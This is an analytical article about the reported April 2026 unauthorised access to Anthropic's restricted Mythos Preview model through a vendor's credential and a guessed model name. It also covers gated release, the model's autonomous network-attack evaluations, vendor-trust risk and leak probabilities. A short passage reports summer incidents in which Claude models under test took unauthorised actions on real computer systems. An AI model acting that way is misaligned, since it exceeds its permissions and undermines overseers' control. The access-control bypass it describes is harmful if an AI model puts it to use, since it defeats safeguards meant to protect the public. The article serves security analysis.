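# What the April 2026 Mythos Preview breach shows about restricting dangerous AI models to vetted partners

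## What happened in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that it kept off general sale because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave the model to a few dozen selected companies and foundations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Offering a model only to chosen users, and on conditions, is called gated release. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day of the announcement. Any argument about gated release based on this case depends on what happened, and fewer facts are firmly established than most retellings suggest.

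### The model and the reason for withholding it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, presents the model's hacking skill as a by-product of its programming skill, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the mistakes in it.

Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses such a flaw to break into or damage a system. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, a corrected version of the program, but the patch protects nobody until the people who run the program install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare. Finding a flaw can therefore lead to a patch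 or a break-in, depending on who finds it and what they do next.

At launch Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with thousands of zero-days across critical infrastructure. One flaw it found was 27 years old and sat in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The company's stated reason for holding the model back was that it had no adequate way to stop misuse. General release would need much stronger safeguards, Anthropic wrote in a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, and neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Defenders and attackers ask a model for many of the same things, which makes it hard to block the attackers without also blocking the defenders. (In June 2026 Anthropic did release a successor to the public, with filters on dangerous requests.)

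Some people were skeptical of the warnings. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Mythos was the first model Anthropic had publicly declared too risky to release. The company, then valued at around $380 billion, was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a frightening product can be good advertising. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing".

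The most useful outside check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

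Exercises of that sort test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

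The institute's testers had told the model to attack and had given it network access. The simulated networks had no human defenders and lacked much of the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained initial access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected better results with more computing time. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The April results are therefore better read as a minimum, and they are enough to make unauthorised access a serious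 matter even without Anthropic's own claims.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work. Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. (Many press reports mention only "40 companies", which leaves out the launch partners.) The purpose was to give defenders a period in which they had a capability that attackers lacked.

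Participants used the model over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and did not receive a copy of it. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it returned. At those rates, one full-length run of the institute's simulated attack, which had a budget of 100 million tokens, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover these charges and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

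Launch partners had received the model weeks before the announcement, according to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post that accuses the company of missing a disclosure duty under its own safety policy. By 22 April, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly had it too, while the Treasury was still asking for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, still did not have it, as Tech Brew noted in *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic later widened the programme.

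### How the group got in

The public learned about Mythos earlier than Anthropic intended. In late March the company left draft blog posts in a publicly readable database because of human error and a misconfigured content management system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Fortune broke the story on 26 March, twelve days before the launch. In one draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities far faster than defenders could cope with. In the same weeks the company also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). No one has reported that either lapse gave outsiders access to Mythos itself, but the draft posts revealed its name and an alarming description of it to people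 who look for unreleased models as a hobby.

The members of the group that got in share a private channel on the chat platform Discord and hunt for information about unreleased models from Anthropic and other developers. According to the longest public extract of Bloomberg's story, which appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group used access that one member already held legitimately through contract work for a company that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group also made an educated guess about where Mythos Preview was located online.

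The guess drew on data stolen from a different firm, Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI systems and works with several leading developers. The stolen material apparently revealed how Anthropic had set up earlier models. Press accounts call the Mercor breach "recent" without dating it, though it must have come before 7 April if the rest of the story is right. According to Bloomberg, Mercor's data only helped the group work out where to look. The permission to enter came from the evaluation work, and Bloomberg withheld the name of the company behind that work for security reasons. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* says the group entered through "Mercor's backdoor", which overstates Mercor's part if Bloomberg is right.

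The group reportedly gained access to the model on 7 April and kept using it. Bloomberg published its story at 9:41 pm UTC on 21 April. Anthropic replied the same day that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment, a computer system set aside for an outside firm that works for Anthropic. It gave this statement to AFP, whose report ran in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Reuters carried the same words in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

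### How much of this is certain

Nearly everything the press has reported about the breach comes from one Bloomberg article, which relied on one source, who was granted anonymity for fear of reprisal. In the extract on Slashdot, "the person" seems to refer to both Bloomberg's source and the contractor whose access the group used. If they are the same, the source knew the events first-hand but also had a strong motive to describe the group as harmless.

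Some of the account is supported by more than that person's word. The source showed Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and used the model in front of them. Unless this was an elaborate hoax, someone outside the approved group could use Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, said the reported access was through a vendor's environment, and did not dispute that access had occurred. But it acknowledged only a report of unauthorised access, not the access itself. It also said it had found no sign of wider damage, but the investigation had just begun and there had been little time to look.

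The rest comes from the source's testimony, including the claim that the group used the model regularly throughout the two weeks. A live demonstration proves access only on the day it takes place, and the public descriptions of the screenshots do not include their dates. The source also told Bloomberg that the group had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

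The account of how the group used the model also comes from the source, who said its members wanted to play with new models and not to cause harm. The source said they gave Mythos Preview tasks like building simple websites and ran no prompts related to cybersecurity. Many news reports repeated this as reassurance. But the source said the group also avoided such prompts to keep Anthropic from noticing, so the restraint may not reflect a lack of interest in hacking. Only usage records could show whether the group really did abstain, and nobody has published any. There is no public evidence of harm from the breach, but the available evidence doesn't rule it out.

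The date of first access, 7 April, also comes from the source, but the reports closest to the original agree on it. Bloomberg wrote that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and the AI Security Institute independently dates that announcement to 7 April. The Verge, in a passage quoted by Daring Fireball, and Tech Brew both give the date as 7 April. Other dates look like mistakes. Breached.Company agrees that access came on launch day but puts launch day at 10 April. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* says the group gained access "just days after" the release, but also says it had been using the model since launch. The OECD's incident database files the breach under 20 April in *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a day before anyone had reported it, probably because the entry also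 covers the National Security Agency's use of the model, which was already in the news.

It is less clear when the access ended than when it began. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access, but he was relaying Bloomberg's article of 21 April. The breach is often said to have lasted "weeks", which therefore means the two weeks up to that article plus an unknown period after it.

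Anthropic could have cleared up most of this but apparently has not. As of early December 2026, it seems to have published no document that reports the findings of its investigation, names the vendor, or states when it cut the group off. Its long security statement of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), responded to different incidents, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems while being tested. Anthropic reported three of these incidents in July, and the AI Security Institute reported another in August. Readers can easily confuse them with the April breach, in which people gained unauthorised access to a model, because the July incidents also involved an outside firm's evaluation environment.

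### A vendor's access, not a partner's

Two kinds of outside organisation had access to Mythos Preview. Vetted partners, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, had Anthropic's approval to use the model for their own defensive work. Vendors were firms working for Anthropic, in this case on evaluating its models. AFP reported in Daily Sabah that the breach occurred in the computer system reserved for external vendors, and that Anthropic uses a small number of them to help with model development. None of the reporting traces the group's access to an employee, account or system belonging to a Glasswing partner.

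This is one of the better-supported parts of the story, because the contractor and the company both pointed to the vendor side and had little reason to coordinate their accounts. The source's unconfirmed claim about other unreleased models would also fit, since someone who evaluates models for a living might well have standing access to several, while a Glasswing account was only for Mythos.

Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, a news aggregator's summary that draws on AFP, says Anthropic described the vendor environment as isolated and separate from the systems that paying customers use. AFP's article, as Daily Sabah printed it, does not include that description and refers only to a system reserved for vendors. The separation is plausible, but it needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

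Some later coverage confused the vendor with the partners. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* named the vendor at fault as "Project Glasswing", which is Anthropic's own access programme and cannot have been the vendor. The failure was among the people Anthropic hired to test the model, not the organisations it had chosen to receive it. On the available evidence, even if Anthropic had turned away every partner, the contractor would still have had a way in for as long as the company wanted outside help evaluating the model.

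## What gated release is, and which part of it failed

In a gated release, a developer offers a model to chosen users on conditions and withholds it from the public. In April 2026, the Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview as planned, but the restriction on public access failed through a contractor who had no part in the partner programme. Developers can also withhold a model without offering it to any partners, so some of what went wrong may not be specific to gated release.

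### The alternatives to a gate

A developer that keeps a model internal does not offer it to anyone outside the company, but developers do hire outside firms to test unreleased models. If the Discord group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, as Bloomberg's source claimed, keeping Mythos Preview internal would not have protected it from this failure. Anthropic called the model a "limited-release research preview" and also used it heavily for its own coding and for generating data.

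Open-weight release is the opposite extreme. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever downloads them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

A gated release screens the people who can use a model, whereas a general release with safeguards lets anyone sign up and the developer tries to block dangerous requests. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* notes that such safeguards are often as simple as hidden instructions to the model, which users can get around ("jailbreak"). A developer can also combine the two, as OpenAI does when it gives security professionals tiered access with graduated safeguards.

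In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps over time. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that could do little more than complete rudimentary sentences. OpenAI published a cut-down version in February 2019, citing fears of misuse, and allowed full access in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts four versions of increasing size over those nine months, during which OpenAI researched the model internally and with outside partners. A gated release instead limits who gets a model, though it can also be one stage of a longer plan. Anthropic has said that its "eventual goal" is for users to deploy Mythos-class models safely at scale, but it did not answer when Nature asked whether "users" included the public.

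### Structured access and differential access

Much of the thinking behind gated release goes back to Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use their AI systems without giving them copies. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from being generally available while preserving safe uses. To do this, the developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from removing those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, provides much of the second protection because users have no copy to modify.

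Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face, described AI release as a gradient of six levels instead of the usual choice between "open" and "closed". At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system. The next four levels are gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to the model), and downloadable models. At the fully open end, the training data and other components are public too. Solaiman treated gating as a separate decision that developers make in addition to choosing between hosting, an API and downloads.

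Gated release and structured access can occur together or separately. A public chatbot provides structured access to anyone, whereas emailing a model's weights to a hundred approved professors would be a gated release without structured access. Mythos Preview had both, which is the stronger combination. Solaiman notes that a developer can revoke access when a gated model is hosted, but that gating a downloadable model is unreliable.

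Differential access is a broader idea than gated release, though people often use the term too narrowly. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed it as a strategy for tilting cybersecurity towards defence by shaping who can use AI hacking capabilities. The report described three approaches. Under "Promote Access", which IAPS recommends for lower-risk capabilities, the developer spreads a tool as widely as possible. Under "Manage Access", the developer controls distribution and puts certain defenders first. "Deny by Default" is the most restrictive, but even there the report recommends giving defenders priority, so that they can prepare for adversaries who will get something similar.

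Project Glasswing looks much like one of the report's proposals, a small coalition of developers and "keystone defenders" who would use AI to test and patch software. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that the report had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as members, and all three became partners. They also insist that "differential" refers to the difference between attackers and defenders, not merely to who gets a model early or at which tier.

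A gate can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. It might admit only approved users for a year and still have no effect on the gap, if the partners repaired little or if attackers got an equally good model elsewhere. A leak to a few hobbyists who build websites breaches the gate but leaves the gap about where it was. The April episode gives much better evidence about whether the gate was breached than about whether the breach did damage.

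### The six tasks of a gate

Running a gate involves six tasks. A developer can do five of them well and still lose control of the model through the sixth.

| Task | What the developer has to do | Result in the April breach, on the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | Decide which organisations and people may use the model | Held for partners; unclear for vendors' staff |
| Proving identity | Check that whoever connects is an approved user | Cannot be judged |
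| Limiting models | Let each identity open only the models it needs | Very probably failed |
| Limiting purpose | Restrict what approved users do with the model | Failed for harmless uses; untested for hacking |
| Watching use | Record activity and notice what does not belong | Failed, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Withdrawing access | Cut off a user who should no longer have the model | Cannot be judged |

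The failure to limit models is the best documented. When a program uses a hosted model, it sends a request to an internet address, along with a credential (anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or key) and usually the name of the model it wants. The computer at the other end should check whether the credential is genuine (authentication) and whether its holder may use that particular model (authorisation).

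The contractor's credential was genuine, according to the extract of Bloomberg's report on Slashdot. Nothing published suggests that it was meant to cover Mythos Preview, and the group had to guess where the model was, which an evaluator assigned to it would hardly have needed to do. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, as saying that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". In a reconstruction by the blogger Kyars (2026), the vendor's environment accepted the contractor's existing access as valid for Mythos. Fry and Kyars were both commenting from outside, but their accounts fit an authorisation check that was missing or far too broad.

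Alternatively, the contractor may have been entitled to evaluate Mythos Preview and let friends use it. In that case, the limit on which models the contractor could use worked, and the failure was in not confirming who was using them. The guessing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The identity check is hard to assess because it is not known how the other members of the group connected. They may have used the contractor's credential, in which case the check accepted a valid credential without establishing who was using it. Or the contractor may have typed in their prompts or shared a screen, in which case the check correctly identified the contractor but did not stop the others from using the model. In 2023, Solaiman listed credential-sharing and screen-sharing among the things a releasing organisation cannot fully monitor.

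Anthropic's choice of partners held up, since no report traces the access to any of them. At the vendor, however, someone paid to evaluate unreleased models also belonged to a group that hunts for them, which in hindsight looks like a poor choice. Nobody has published how the vendor screened its contractors, or whether Anthropic asked about it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, drew the usual lesson in his interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, that companies need to limit who can reach their most vital systems.

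The limit on purpose failed, but the failure did little harm. Partners had the model for defensive security work, and the contractor presumably had other models for evaluation. The group built simple websites, which fits neither purpose. Whether anything would have stopped a request for a working exploit matters more, but the breach doesn't show this, because the group says it never made such a request.

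On monitoring, Hart (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that a reporter uncovered the breach, not Anthropic. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, which should have let it stop unauthorised access, especially in such a small rollout. The group avoided hacking prompts that might have set off an alarm, but this only partly excuses Anthropic, because an account that shouldn't have access to a model is suspicious whatever its prompts. Anthropic may have noticed something before Bloomberg called and said nothing about it.

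The public record is thinnest on the withdrawal of access. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* observed in the spring that the scope, duration and extent of the access were unconfirmed, and they still are. It is also unclear whether Anthropic should already have cut off the person who worked for the contractor. Breached.Company writes that this person's credentials "still functioned", which suggests they should have expired. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes a current employee of the contractor, who would have needed working credentials. Bloomberg's wording, that the person had "performed contract work", fits either version.

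### Why an unpublished location is not a control

The contractor's ordinary permissions were most likely enough to access Mythos Preview. The only barrier seems to have been that Anthropic had not told the contractor where to find the model, which kept out only people who did not look for it.

An address is hard to keep secret. Every legitimate user must have it, and it appears in program code, configuration files, logs and setup instructions, which people guard less carefully than passwords. Companies also tend to name things by a pattern because it makes systems easier to run. Someone who knows the addresses of four earlier models can make a fair guess at the fifth, and there is no penalty for a wrong guess. The data stolen from Mercor reportedly gave the group that pattern.

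Even an address that nobody could guess would not replace an authorisation check. Everyone uses the same address, so it does not identify who is using it, and the developer cannot cut off one user without moving the model to a new address for everyone.

Random, unguessable addresses are still worth having because they make discovery harder. Underhill recommends them, and so does Knowledge Space's *Claude Mythos leak and AI supply chain security*. But anyone who learns such an address can pass it on, so it works at best like one password shared by all users.

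This is an old mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the errors that make software insecure, attributes some authorisation failures to developers assuming that attackers cannot modify certain inputs, such as the headers and cookies sent with a web request. The model name in a request is the same kind of input, because the user supplies it and can change it.

### Hard cases

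If an employee of a vetted partner lends an account to a friend, the friend's use is a breach, but the release is still gated because Anthropic has not offered the model to anyone new. This example is the closest to the April case, except that it involves a partner instead of a vendor. If the employee lends the account to a colleague at the same firm, the employee may have broken a rule about accounts, but access to the model has stayed within the approved organisation.

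A partner that turns the model on someone else's systems poses a different problem, because the user, credential and model are all authorised and only the purpose is wrong. Whether the work is allowed depends on the terms of access, not on who owns the system. According to Breached.Company, the additional organisations were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source ones, and open-source software usually belongs to other people. A log of requests may not show whether the work was permitted, because a search for flaws looks much the same either way.

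A gate on a model does not protect the model's findings, so a developer needs separate rules for those. If a partner lets no unauthorised person use the model but leaks the flaws found with it, the gate has held by the definition. An attacker who receives a list of zero-days still has some of the most dangerous things the model can produce, and doesn't need the model itself. Closing the partner's account would not help, because only installed patches remove the flaws.

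LLaMA shows why it matters what approved users receive. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave this language model's weights to approved researchers, and the weights soon became public. Knowledge Space attributes the leak to a researcher and says the weights spread through 4chan, an anonymous message board. It also lists Miqu-1-70b, a model that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer leaked in 2024. LLaMA's release was gated because Meta chose the users and set conditions, but Meta could control access only until each user downloaded the weights. After that, it depended indefinitely on every recipient's discretion.

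*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can train them out. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a later Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. The main practical obstacle left is hardware, since large models do not run on ordinary personal computers, but this would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

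A developer can cut off leaked access to a hosted model, but it cannot recall leaked weights. No report suggests that the Discord group obtained the weights of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. Cutting off access prevents future use, but it does not retrieve anything a user has already obtained, such as a working exploit. The weights of a hosted model can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

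### Containment, vendor security or governance

Commentators disagreed about what kind of failure this was, partly because they used the same words for different things. Hart treated it as a failure of containment because Anthropic had called a model too dangerous for the public and then let outsiders into it. In AI safety, however, containment often means keeping a model from acting where it should not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* separates misuse by people from loss of control over a model, and warns that unauthorised users might cause both at once. There is no sign that the model escaped during the April breach. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in the summer, in which models under test reached real computer systems, were containment failures in the stricter sense.

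The case for blaming vendor security rests on how the group got in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* argues that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor with credentials. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) likewise advised its readers, mostly security professionals, to scrutinise AI vendors more closely. If the contractor shared a credential, the vendor's supervision of its staff plainly matters.

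But a vendor can only pass on access that it has. Mythos Preview was a hosted model, so a computer run by Anthropic, or on its behalf, presumably answered the group's requests. Either that computer did not check whether the vendor's account covered Mythos, or somebody had given the account a permission broad enough to include it. Anthropic would be at least partly responsible in both cases. The published reporting does not identify which system allowed the requests, and knowing that would help settle the dispute more than any of the commentary.

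The Next Web called the episode "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure", and the case for a governance failure seems stronger. Governance means the decisions about who may reach a model, which checks must be in place before launch and who verifies them. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry has dealt with this kind of failure for 20 years. Hart notes that the Mercor breach was also known before the model's release. Anthropic therefore had reason to assume that outsiders could work out its naming scheme. Before it announced the model on 7 April, it could have changed the scheme or made sure that knowing it was useless without specific permission for Mythos Preview.

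## Whether leaks become inevitable as more people hold credentials

The contractor in the April breach was one of many people with some kind of access to Anthropic's models, and a common reaction was that a group that large will always leak eventually. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because about 40 companies had Mythos Preview, which probably gave thousands of people access. He said that the more companies Anthropic added to its "elite group", the more likely the model was to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

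The argument assumes that 40 organisations means thousands of people with credentials, and that each person adds some chance of a leak. The first assumption is a guess, because nobody has published the number of users. There were more than 50 organisations including the launch partners, but the number of people depended on how freely each one gave out access. Fifty organisations would have 2,000 users if each gave access to 40 people, but only 250 if each limited it to a security team of five. The second assumption is hard to dispute, since anyone can lose a password or lend an account to a friend. Whether a leak is "bound to happen" depends on how many users there are and how likely each one is to cause a leak.

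### The arithmetic

Suppose that each person has a probability p of leaking access in a given year, so the probability that this person does not leak it is 1 − p. If n people act independently of each other, the probability that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for a gated AI model, so the values below are purely illustrative.

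| People with credentials | Chance of a leak in a year if p = 0.0005 | Chance of a leak in a year if p = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 250 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 10% |

Lindner is right that adding people adds risk, and the increase is steep. But even in the worst case in the table, the chance of getting through the year without a leak is better than one in three. The length of time matters as much as the number of people. With 2,000 people and the higher value of p, the chance of a leak is about 39% over six months and 95% over three years. "Bound to happen" is a fair description of a leak if the restriction lasts for years, but less so if the developer needs it for only a few months.

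The same formula suggests that the number of people with access is a poor explanation for this particular leak, which reportedly happened on the day of the announcement. With 2,000 people and the higher value of p, the chance of a leak on any given day is about 0.3%. For a 50% chance of a leak on the first day, each person would need about a 12% chance of leaking access per year, which is implausibly high for security staff at large companies. Launch partners had already had the model for some weeks, but including those weeks raises the 0.3% to several per cent at most. The timing more plausibly came from the group itself, whose members were already hunting for unreleased models and learned from the announcement that there was a new one to find.

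### Unequal people and shared systems

The formula uses the same p for everyone, but people differ enormously in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 1,999 people each have a 0.01% chance of leaking access in a year and one person has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 59%, and removing that one person reduces it to 18%. For a given average p, these differences make at least one leak slightly more likely, but they also mean that a developer may gain more from finding the few riskiest people than from cutting the list in half. The contractor in April looks like one of those people, and evaluation work probably attracts more model-hunting enthusiasts than a bank's security department does.

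The formula also assumes that people leak independently. But colleagues share login systems, rules and managers, so they tend to be careful or careless together. In the extreme case, everyone at a company leaks or nobody does. Forty companies that each had a 0.05% chance of leaking in a given year would then produce a leak in only 2% of years, however many people they employed. Real companies fall between this extreme and full independence, so treating each employee as a separate risk probably overstates the chance of a leak.

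Shared systems can also make leaks much more likely, because a single fault raises p for everyone who uses them. If the server that answered the Discord group's requests did not check which models a credential covered, every holder of a similar credential could have opened Mythos Preview by guessing its name. In that case, n in the formula should be the number of people whose credentials the system would accept, rather than the number of approved users. In April, those people included at least one whom nobody seems to have approved for this model.

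The most important weakness in the inevitability argument is that p, each person's chance of leaking, is not fixed. When p is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on n times p, so making each person ten times less likely to leak does as much good as removing nine people out of ten. IANS noted that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques, and there are ordinary defences against most of them. A developer can make credentials expire after a day, limit each one to named models, or tie it to a particular work computer so that a friend cannot use it from home. These measures would not stop an approved user from typing in a friend's questions, and no one has shown that they would cut p tenfold. Still, a developer that has not tried them has little basis for blaming a leak on the number of its partners.

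### Transitive trust

A developer can count its partners and, with some effort, their users, but it is much harder to count the people who work for its vendors or for the firms those vendors hire. Chen and Anwar (2026), in *Fortress and Gatekeeper*, use the term "transitive trust" for the way a customer who trusts a company also relies, usually unknowingly, on every vendor the company has let in. Those vendors may have vendors of their own, whose weaknesses the company also inherits.

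Chen and Anwar's example is a breach in November 2025 at Mixpanel, a firm OpenAI used to analyse activity on its website. On 8 November, Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages meant to trick its employees into revealing their login details. The next day it learned that an attacker had exported customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

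The attacker may have obtained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said its own systems were not breached and that the data included no conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel and reviewed the security of its other vendors. On 19 December it corrected its account of who was affected, adding some ChatGPT users to the API customers it had first named.

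Chen and Anwar analyse this as a chain of delegation. Customers relied on OpenAI, OpenAI relied on Mixpanel, and Mixpanel relied on its employees, and each could see little of what the next was doing. They argue that the usual checks on vendors, such as questionnaires, certificates and annual audits, describe a vendor's security on a single day, while the risk depends on what its employees do day to day. Another difficulty is that the vendor holds the evidence. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the data 16 days after discovering the breach. The Mythos breach lasted about as long before Bloomberg reported it.

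Companies usually classify data by sensitivity, with passwords at the top and technical details near the bottom. Chen and Anwar suggest classifying it by what an attacker could do with it. Their approach fits the Mythos case especially well, because by that standard the stolen Mercor data about Anthropic's earlier models was more dangerous than it looked.

Their paper is limited to one incident and to public documents, and they present it as a way to refine a theory rather than test one. The Mixpanel attacker took customer records but did not gain the use of a model. The case shows how a weakness can travel along a chain of firms, but not how often this happens.

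Vetted partners rely on vendors of their own. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, a Salesloft application, and used them to take customer data from a second vendor, Salesforce. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that the companies hit included Google and Cisco, which both later became launch partners in Project Glasswing. Both have some of the best security teams in the world, but they were still exposed through a vendor's product.

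### How often third parties are involved in breaches

The statistic most often quoted on this subject comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects data on security breaches from almost a hundred organisations every year. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from October 2024 to November 2025. A third party was involved in 48% of them, up from 30% in the previous edition. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported that the figure was 15% in the edition before that.

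These numbers are alarming, but they cannot be used to estimate p. They give the share of breaches that involved a third party, whereas Lindner's argument depends on the share of third parties that cause a breach. Calculating that would require knowing how many vendor relationships went through the year without incident, and Verizon's sample contains only incidents.

The category is also much broader than it sounds. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), Verizon includes breaches in which attackers exploit a flaw in a vendor's software, take data a vendor stores, or use a vendor's connection to get into a customer's systems. Only the last closely resembles what happened to Anthropic. Across all breaches, Verizon found that attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%.

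Verizon's data on repair times may be more relevant. When vendors' cloud accounts had weak passwords or badly set permissions, fixing half of the problems took almost eight months. An overly broad permission is one of the most likely explanations for the April breach. If Anthropic's vendors are typical, a fault like that could easily outlast the period in which restricting access is useful.

### Leaks from Microsoft's programme for security firms

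A closer precedent for Project Glasswing is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which started in 2008. Microsoft gives selected security firms technical details of flaws in its products before it releases the patches, so that the firms can prepare protections for their customers. The details sometimes include proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. Microsoft says members get a "head start", which Glasswing was also supposed to provide. In April 2021 the programme had 81 participants in three tiers, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral, and the top tier sometimes received details weeks in advance.

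The one confirmed leak came in March 2012, when Microsoft patched a critical flaw in its remote desktop software and proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that the researcher who found the flaw recognised his own code, and that markers used by Microsoft's security team pointed to MAPP as the source. Microsoft then announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, had broken its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft expelled the firm and tightened its controls. SecurityWeek described this as the programme's first violation.

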